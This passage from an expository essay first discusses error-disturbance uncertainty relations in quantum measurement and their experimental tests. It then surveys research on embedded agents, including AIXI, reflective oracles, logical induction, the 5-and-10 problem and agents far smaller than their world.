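If the reading is perfect, *ε* is 0 and only Δ*x* *η* ≥ *ħ*/2 remains. The disturbance can then be very small if the electron's position had a large enough initial spread. The product *εη* is 0, so it has no positive lower bound.

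Erhart, Sponar and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental demonstration of a universally valid error-disturbance uncertainty relation in spin-measurements*, tested this with neutrons from a research reactor in Vienna. A neutron has a spin, and measuring it along any direction gives +1 or −1. The team prepared neutrons with spin along *z*. The first apparatus was meant to measure the spin along *x*, but the team deliberately turned it away from *x* by an angle. A second apparatus then measured the spin along *y* to show how much the first measurement had disturbed it. For these neutrons, the limit on the right-hand side is 1, and the theory predicts the following values.

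| Angle | Error *ε* | Disturbance *η* | Product *εη* | Ozawa's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 40° | 0.68 | 1.08 | 0.74 | 2.51 |
| 90° | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

The measurements agreed well with the theory. At every angle, the product was below 1 and Ozawa's sum was above it.

In *Violation of Heisenberg's Measurement-Disturbance Relationship by Weak Measurements*, Rozema, Darabi and colleagues (2012) describe a similar test, done in Toronto with the polarisation of photons. Before each photon reached the main apparatus, they measured it so gently that they barely disturbed it. Such a measurement reveals little about one photon, but the average over many is informative. The limit in their experiment was about 0.80, and the product of error and disturbance was below it at every setting. They concluded that Heisenberg's relation is correct for states but wrong "if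 naively applied to measurement".

Busch and colleagues replied that Heisenberg was right if we define error and disturbance as properties of the measuring device. To find the error, we test the device on particles whose positions we know, and take the worst typical deviation. We find the disturbance in the same way, using particles with known momentum. Busch and colleagues proved that the product of the error and the disturbance is at least *ħ*/2, even if someone uses detailed knowledge of the device to try to correct the momentum afterwards.

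The neutron experiment shows how much the definition of error matters. Neutrons with spin along *z* give +1 half the time when measured along either *x* or *y*. An apparatus turned by 90°, so that it measures *y* instead of *x*, therefore still gives the right proportions of +1 and −1 for *x*, yet its error under Ozawa's definition is 1.41. If we compared only the proportions, we would find no error until we tested the apparatus on neutrons in another state.

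Ozawa answered in *Disproving Heisenberg's error-disturbance relation* (2013) with models of position measurement that have no error and only a finite disturbance in every state. But a disturbance that is finite in every state can still have no upper limit across all states, so its worst case can be infinite. Busch, Lahti and Werner (2014), in *Measurement Uncertainty*, say that the two sides disagree about definitions, not mathematics.

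The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds Ozawa's definitions unconvincing, because his error can be zero for a particular state even when the device gives the wrong distribution of results. It also criticizes the alternative, a limit on the worst case, because we can learn nothing from it about a particular electron, which the device may hardly disturb. The dispute continues. Kosugi defines the error by comparing the reading with the position *after* the measurement, and argues that Heisenberg's product then has a minimum for each individual result, though the proof leaves one step to a later paper. Under all these definitions there is some trade-off between error and disturbance, but only some of them set a minimum for the product of the two.

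### Instruments made of the same stuff

The sceptic's analogy is right in one respect. In von Neumann's model, we could subtract the kick if the pointer were exempt from the uncertainty relation, but it isn't, because it is made of the same kind of matter as everything else, including us.

An instrument can be physical without being part of what it measures. A physicist measuring an electron isn't part of the electron, so Breuer's theorem about systems that contain their observers doesn't apply. Self-reference plays no role either, since Kennard's proof of the uncertainty principle doesn't involve an observer. Wolpert's limit on two devices inferring each other doesn't depend on quantum mechanics, so it resembles Heisenberg's relation only in form. The Wigner's friend thought experiment raises the separate question of whether one observer's result is a fact for another.

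The analogy is weakest in the social sciences. A published forecast that changes an election is interference in Ismael's sense, not disturbance. Asking people questions can disturb them, but researchers can often measure the effect. Suppose they randomly divide 20,000 people into two equal groups, ask only the first group whether they intend to vote, and then compare turnout in the official records. If 66% of the first group voted and 62% of the second, the question raised turnout by about 4 percentage points. Busch and colleagues use the same kind of comparison to define the disturbance of momentum. The researchers might reduce the effect by wording the question more neutrally, and no known law sets a minimum size for it.

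## How can an artificial agent model a world that contains it?

The theorems of Wolpert and Breuer set limits on what any observer inside the universe can do, but engineers who build artificial agents also need to know what remains possible. A warehouse robot, for example, has to predict the movements of people and other robots, some of which depend on what the robot does next. Demski and Garrabrant had machines like this in mind when they wrote about Alexei and Emmy. The robot is in Emmy's position, but most of the mathematics of ideal reasoning describes agents like Alexei.

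### An ideal agent outside its world

The best-known ideal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. At each step, AIXI takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses about the world are computer programs. A program *q* remains a candidate as long as it would have produced everything AIXI has received so far, given AIXI's actions. If *q* is *ℓ*(*q*) bits long, its weight is 2<sup>−*ℓ*(*q*)</sup>, so a 10-bit program has about 1,000 times the weight of a 20-bit one.

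To choose an action, AIXI compares plans, each of which specifies what to do after every possible series of observations. The value of a plan *π* is

*V*(*π*) = Σ<sub>*q*</sub> 2<sup>−*ℓ*(*q*)</sup> *R*(*q*, *π*),

where *R*(*q*, *π*) is the future reward that the plan would earn if *q* were the true program, and the sum covers all the remaining candidates. AIXI takes the first action of the best plan.

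Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every world that a computer could simulate. But AIXI is not a program, because no algorithm can tell which of all possible programs would eventually produce the right observations. A world that contained AIXI would therefore not be among AIXI's hypotheses. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) add that AIXI assumes that nothing around it can change how it chooses. A robot that worked like this could learn that fire destroys furniture, but none of its hypotheses would include a fire that damaged its ability to choose.

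An obvious repair is to make AIXI predict its own actions along with its observations. Wyeth and Hutter call this version "joint AIXI" and study it in a very simple world, where each observation repeats the action before it. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes reliably confident of this pattern, however much data it receives. No computer could choose such a sequence, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI ever would. If we rescale the predictor's probabilities to add up to 1, it does learn every deterministic world of this kind. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it also learns worlds that involve chance.

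### When the true world is not among the hypotheses

AIXI learns by Bayes' rule. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a starting probability, then raises or lowers that probability according to how well the hypothesis predicted each observation. If a hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/1,000, the learner gives any series of observations at least 1/1,000 of the probability that the hypothesis gave it. The learner's total error, measured in bits, can therefore exceed the hypothesis's by at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, however many observations it makes.

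This guarantee applies to every hypothesis on the learner's list, even if they are all false. If one of them is true, the learner's predictions are also guaranteed to converge on the true probabilities. Demski and Garrabrant warn that without a true hypothesis, the learner's beliefs may oscillate forever, its probabilities may not match how often things happen, and it may misidentify causes.

A coin shows how this can happen. Suppose that a learner considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads two-thirds of the time and that it lands heads one-third of the time. The coin is actually fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of two-thirds, and each tail halves them. If the odds start even, then after *h* heads and *t* tails they are

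2<sup>*h*−*t*</sup> to 1.

With a fair coin, *h* − *t* eventually reaches every whole number, positive and negative. The learner is 99.9% sure that the chance of heads is two-thirds when the difference reaches 10, and equally sure that it is one-third when the difference reaches −10. The learner never settles on either hypothesis, and whenever it is nearly sure of one, its prediction for the next toss is off by about 17 percentage points. The weaker guarantee still holds, because the learner predicts almost as well as the better of the two hypotheses, even though both are wrong.

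An embedded agent will usually lack a true hypothesis, because a full description of its world won't fit in its memory. How much this matters depends on which other hypotheses it considers. If we added the hypothesis that the coin lands heads 49% of the time, the learner would settle on it and predict very well. A learner without the true hypothesis can therefore still find a good approximation, but there is no longer a mathematical guarantee that it will.

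### Agents that model one another

Including the truth among an agent's hypotheses is especially hard when the world contains other learners. Suppose two machines, A and B, play a game repeatedly, and each has a list of strategies the other might be using. A's list should include B's actual strategy. But B chooses the best response to its beliefs about A, so B's strategy depends on B's own list.

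Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, explain why we can't just add the missing strategy. If we add B's strategy to A's list, A's beliefs change, and A's best response may change too. The new response may be missing from B's list. If we add it there, B's strategy may change, and the new strategy may be missing from A's list. We need lists that already contain the best responses to beliefs over the strategies in them, which is another kind of fixed point. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem, because each player has to give the other's true strategy at least some probability.

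*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a small solution for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in the form of a list of strategies. In each round of this game, a player does better by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Every strategy on the list cooperates until some chosen round or until anyone defects, whichever comes first, and then always defects. Whatever probabilities a player gives to these strategies, one of them is a best response. However, the list covers only one game and leaves out any player who forgives a defection.

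### An oracle that answers at random

For a much larger list, machines need a way to predict other machines like themselves. Two machines can't simply run each other's programs, because each would have to simulate the other simulating it, without end. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, replaced simulation with an oracle, an imaginary device that any machine can consult. A question to the oracle names a machine *M*, which outputs 0 or 1, and a probability *p*. The oracle is reflective if it follows two rules:

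- If *M* outputs 1 with a probability greater than *p*, the oracle answers "above".
- If *M* outputs 1 with a probability less than *p*, the oracle answers "below".

If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may choose its answer at random. *M* can consult the oracle too, even about itself.

This lets us build a machine that tries to contradict the oracle. Suppose that *M* asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above or below 0.8. After "above" it outputs 0, and after "below" it outputs 1. Let *r* be the probability that the oracle answers "above", so that *M* outputs 1 with probability 1 − *r*. If 1 − *r* were greater than 0.8, the oracle would always have to answer "above", and *M* would never output 1. If it were less than 0.8, the oracle would always have to answer "below", and *M* would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so

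1 − *r* = 0.8, and *r* = 0.2.

The oracle answers "above" one time in five, and *M* outputs 1 four times in five. This breaks neither rule, because the probability of a 1 is exactly 0.8. If *M* queries the oracle about one half instead, the result is the same fixed point as the forecast of one half for the light box. The oracle avoids the contradiction because it only has to get the probability right, not each output.

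Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle can follow these rules for all machines at once. They then used it to build agents that choose between two actions. Each agent asks the oracle about a machine that outputs 1 with a probability above one half if action 1 has the higher expected payoff, and below one half if action 0 does. The agent then acts on the answer. In the game of Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The oracle has to answer both players at random, so each shows heads half the time. In every game, these agents reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Game theorists usually have to specify the players separately from the rest of the world, but here the players are some of the machines in it.

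Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem for a list that includes every computable strategy as well as best responses to beliefs about the list. The players don't need to know which game they are playing. Each player picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Eventually the players will very likely play nearly best responses to one another.

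Nobody could build a reflective oracle. A program can approximate one with estimates that converge on the right probabilities, but nobody can tell how close they are at any moment. The agents also need unlimited processing power. They all consult the same oracle, which gives them a way to coordinate that two robots from different manufacturers would lack. For example, if two drivers have to choose a side of the road, both driving on the left and both driving on the right are equilibria, and the oracle determines which one they reach.

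### Beliefs as prices

A real agent also can't work out everything its beliefs imply, but the laws of probability don't allow it to be uncertain about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, this follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so an ideal Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of the sum. An agent with limited time needs probabilities for such statements, including statements about what its own program will do.

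Garrabrant and colleagues treat these probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. Each day, the machine sets prices for some statements while a slow program keeps proving theorems. Imaginary traders, whose strategies a computer can calculate fairly quickly, buy and sell at these prices. A trader exploits the machine if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay within some limit. The machine is a *logical inductor* if no such trader can exploit it.

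Many useful properties follow from this condition. If the price of a share kept moving between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60, making 20 cents each time. The prices of a logical inductor must therefore eventually settle. If no quick method can predict distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents, because a trader could profit from any other lasting price.

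Garrabrant and colleagues show that logical inductors are possible by describing an algorithm that sets prices for a growing group of traders. Each day the algorithm adds a trader, limits every trader's budget, and finds prices at which the group as a whole would gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because each trader's trades must change continuously with prices, the same condition that ensured a correct election forecast.

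Some of the statements are about the machine's own prices, such as "The price of this statement on day *n* will be below 80 cents." If the price on that day is 70 cents, the statement is true and a share is worth $1, so traders will buy. If the price is 90 cents, the statement is false and traders will sell. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for a series of such statements, one for each day, the price approaches 80 cents and ends up so close that no quick trader can tell which side of 80 cents it is on. Each statement is still either true or false, and after day *n* anyone with enough computing power can find out which.

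The machine also learns what its current prices are. If some easily described series of its prices always stays between 60 and 70 cents, it eventually prices this fact near $1. It can be wrong about prices very close to either limit, but these errors shrink over time.

It is harder for a machine to trust its own later beliefs. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), the same researchers compare this with Gödel's second theorem, by which a consistent system that includes arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. A logical inductor has a weaker kind of self-trust. If it learns that it will later price a statement above 70 cents, it should now price it at at least about 70 cents. But even this fails if the machine learns its later price too precisely. For example, the statement "this statement's price tomorrow will be below 80 cents" is false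 if that price is 81 cents, so a machine that learned this today should price the statement at 0. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore proved self-trust only for slightly imprecise information about later prices.

Logical induction takes an enormous amount of computation. The algorithm has no definite running time, because its speed depends on the order in which it considers the traders, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it impractical. Most of the guarantees apply only in the long run, and no algorithm can calculate how long that is. If an algorithm could calculate how long the price of any provable statement takes to come within a given distance of $1, we could use it to separate provable statements from unprovable ones, which is impossible. A logical inductor also doesn't choose actions, or even which problems to work on.

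### A true belief that leads to a bad choice

Accurate beliefs about itself can interfere with an agent's decisions. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and knows that it receives whatever it takes. It looks for proofs about what it would receive in each case. If it finds a proof that taking $5 pays more, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

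Let *S* be the statement "If the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets nothing." Suppose the agent can find a proof of *S*. It will then take the $5, which makes the first half of *S* true. The second half is also true, because logicians count "if *X*, then *Y*" as true whenever *X* is false. So if *S* is provable, *S* is true. The agent's logical system can prove this, and by Löb's theorem, any such system that proves "if *S* is provable, then *S*" can also prove *S*. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

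The proof has no error, and *S* is true. The agent chooses badly because "if" in logic doesn't mean what a person means by "if I took the $10". Using probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. An agent certain that it won't take the $10 gives that action a probability of 0, so calculating what would follow from it would require dividing by 0. Ismael's patient had to leave her decision open while she made it, and an artificial agent seems to have to do something similar. The difficulty comes from using a model to choose, and it arises even when the model is correct.

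### Learning about a universe that includes the learner

Researchers have also tried to build the agent into its hypotheses from the start. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* proposes hypotheses that cover both the physical state of the universe and the results of computations. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform uses such a hypothesis to determine, roughly, which computations the universe is running. An agent can then locate itself by finding where the universe runs the agent's program. "Infra-Bayesian" means that a hypothesis may allow a range of probabilities instead of fixing each one. The theory needs this range because an agent that is already certain of a program's result can't meaningfully ask whether the universe is running the program. The approach gives the agent no special place outside physics, but it limits the agent's preferences in an odd way.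 Roughly, the agent can't prefer that a computation not run, although most people would prefer that nobody ran a simulation of someone in pain.

Meulemans and colleagues stay closer to AIXI. Their agents consider possible "universes", each of which predicts the agent's own actions as well as its observations. An agent's action can then be evidence about the rest of the universe, particularly about other agents that resemble it. As in AIXI, simpler hypotheses get more weight, which favours universes where agents resemble each other. Two copies of a 1,000-bit program take only slightly more than 1,000 bits to describe, while two unrelated programs of that length take about 2,000.

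Suppose such an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Let *s* be the probability the agent assigns to the other player making the same choice as it does. Its expected score is 3*s* if it cooperates and *s* + 5(1 − *s*) if it defects, so it should cooperate if *s* is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. Many decision theorists object that its choice doesn't cause the other player's choice, and that it should therefore defect whatever *s* is. Both sides can accept the same value of *s*, but they disagree about what counts as a good reason to act.

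To deal with the grain of truth problem, Meulemans and colleagues proved that there is a predictor, the Reflective Universal Inductor, that can make consistent predictions about universes containing agents that use it. These agents learn to predict themselves and one another. They start with a list that includes every computable universe, which no real machine could work through. The guarantee of accurate prediction also covers only what actually happens, so an agent that never tries an action may stay wrong about its effects, just as the agent that took the $5 never learned what taking the $10 would have paid.

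### A world that is always bigger

Unlike these idealised agents, real machines have finite memories. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) defines a world in which every agent must be smaller than its surroundings. The world is *universal*, meaning it can run any algorithm, and *local*, meaning each part changes by the same rule, based only on its own state and those of its neighbours. Conway's Game of Life is an example. An agent is a finite patch of this world, with parts that serve as its inputs, outputs and internal state.

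In the Game of Life, a patch of 10 by 10 cells has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states. Its next state depends on its own cells and on the 44 cells around it. To predict it two steps ahead, we need the 96 cells in a ring two cells wide. Since the patch has finitely many states, it can't produce every pattern of behaviour.

Lewandowski and colleagues proved that if an agent's surroundings affect its internal state only through its inputs, the agent faces the standard machine learning problem of acting on a world it can only partly observe. Such an agent is part of its world, but a boundary separates its patch from the rest, much as Alexei is separated from his game. Emmy has no such neat boundary, because her surroundings can also change her internal state without going through her inputs, as when a hammer blow damages a robot's processor rather than reaching it through the camera.

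They also propose a measure of how well an agent goes on adapting, called *interactivity*. Let *K*(*future*) be the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's inputs and outputs over some future period, and let *K*(*future* | *past*) be the length of the shortest program that does so when it is given the agent's past. Then

interactivity = *K*(*future*) − *K*(*future* | *past*).

Three ways of producing 1,000 bits show how this works.

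| The next 1,000 bits | *K*(*future*) | *K*(*future* \| *past*) | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | close to 0 | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| New coin tosses | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | close to 0 |
| A replay of 1,000 old coin tosses | about 1,000 | close to 0 | about 1,000 |

High interactivity requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from the past. The last row suggests a weakness in the measure, because a machine that replays a recording scores high without adapting to anything. Lewandowski and colleagues describe the link between interactivity and adaptation as a speculative thesis.

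No algorithm can calculate *K* in general, so they replace it with a score based on prediction error. The score is the total error of a predictor that stops learning minus the total error of one that continues. If these totals are 50 and 20, the score is 30. They prove that an agent seeking a high score does worse if it stops learning. This follows almost immediately from the definition, because once the agent stops learning, the two predictors make the same errors and the score is 0. The proof doesn't show that an agent with some other aim, such as keeping a room at 20 °C, must learn forever.

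In the experiments, the agent observed only its own outputs. One version chose its outputs with a deep linear network, whose layers only multiply and add. It maintained a high score by producing a changing wave, which a simple rule could predict from moment to moment, though no fixed simple rule could do so for long. Adding layers raised the score considerably, while widening them helped only slightly. The other version used a more common kind of network, which also replaces negative values with zero. Its score collapsed, and its outputs had no predictable pattern. These results are useful for understanding learning methods, but we can learn little from them about how a small agent copes with a large world, because the agent observed only itself.

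### Does this work support the sceptic?

Demski and Garrabrant write that self-reference makes it "in a certain sense impossible" for an agent's model to reflect the world accurately. Their example is a map that includes an unfinished road. The road's builders will read the map and then build the road somewhere else. The map has the same problem as a forecast shown to the light box, but it can still show every hill and river in the right place. The example supports the incompleteness claim, but it gives no reason to think that where the map places the hills depends on the mapmaker's standpoint.

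The mathematical results also assume that there is a fact of the matter. Garrabrant and colleagues pay their traders according to which statements are true, and Meulemans and colleagues measure how far an agent's predictions are from the true probabilities. Neither measure of success would make sense if there were nothing for the agent's model to match. Both groups assume such facts without arguing for them, so their results neither refute nor support the totality claim.

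The perspective claim has more support, because every learner has to start with some weighting of hypotheses. AIXI's starting weights depend on the language in which its programs are written. If a hypothesis needs 20 more bits in one language than in another, it starts with about a millionth of the weight. But this difference is fixed, so evidence can outweigh it. If the hypothesis gives each observation twice the probability that its rivals do, 20 observations make up for it. When evidence is scarce, the starting language matters for longer, as did Ana's and Ben's first estimates of the coin. This dependence doesn't come from being inside the world, since AIXI, which is outside the world it models, has it too.

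Most of these researchers treat self-inclusion as a design problem, and their solutions are approximate. No proposal has yet combined limited computing power, a body that the world can damage, and a guarantee of good decisions. Demski and Garrabrant defend unrealistic models because studying an algorithm that nobody could run can help theorists understand ones that people can run. They also warn that an idealisation can remove what we want to understand, as AIXI does by being larger than its world. These problems matter less to an engineer with a more modest aim, since a warehouse robot can mark its own position on its map as accurately as it marks the shelves, even if it cannot predict its own next decision.
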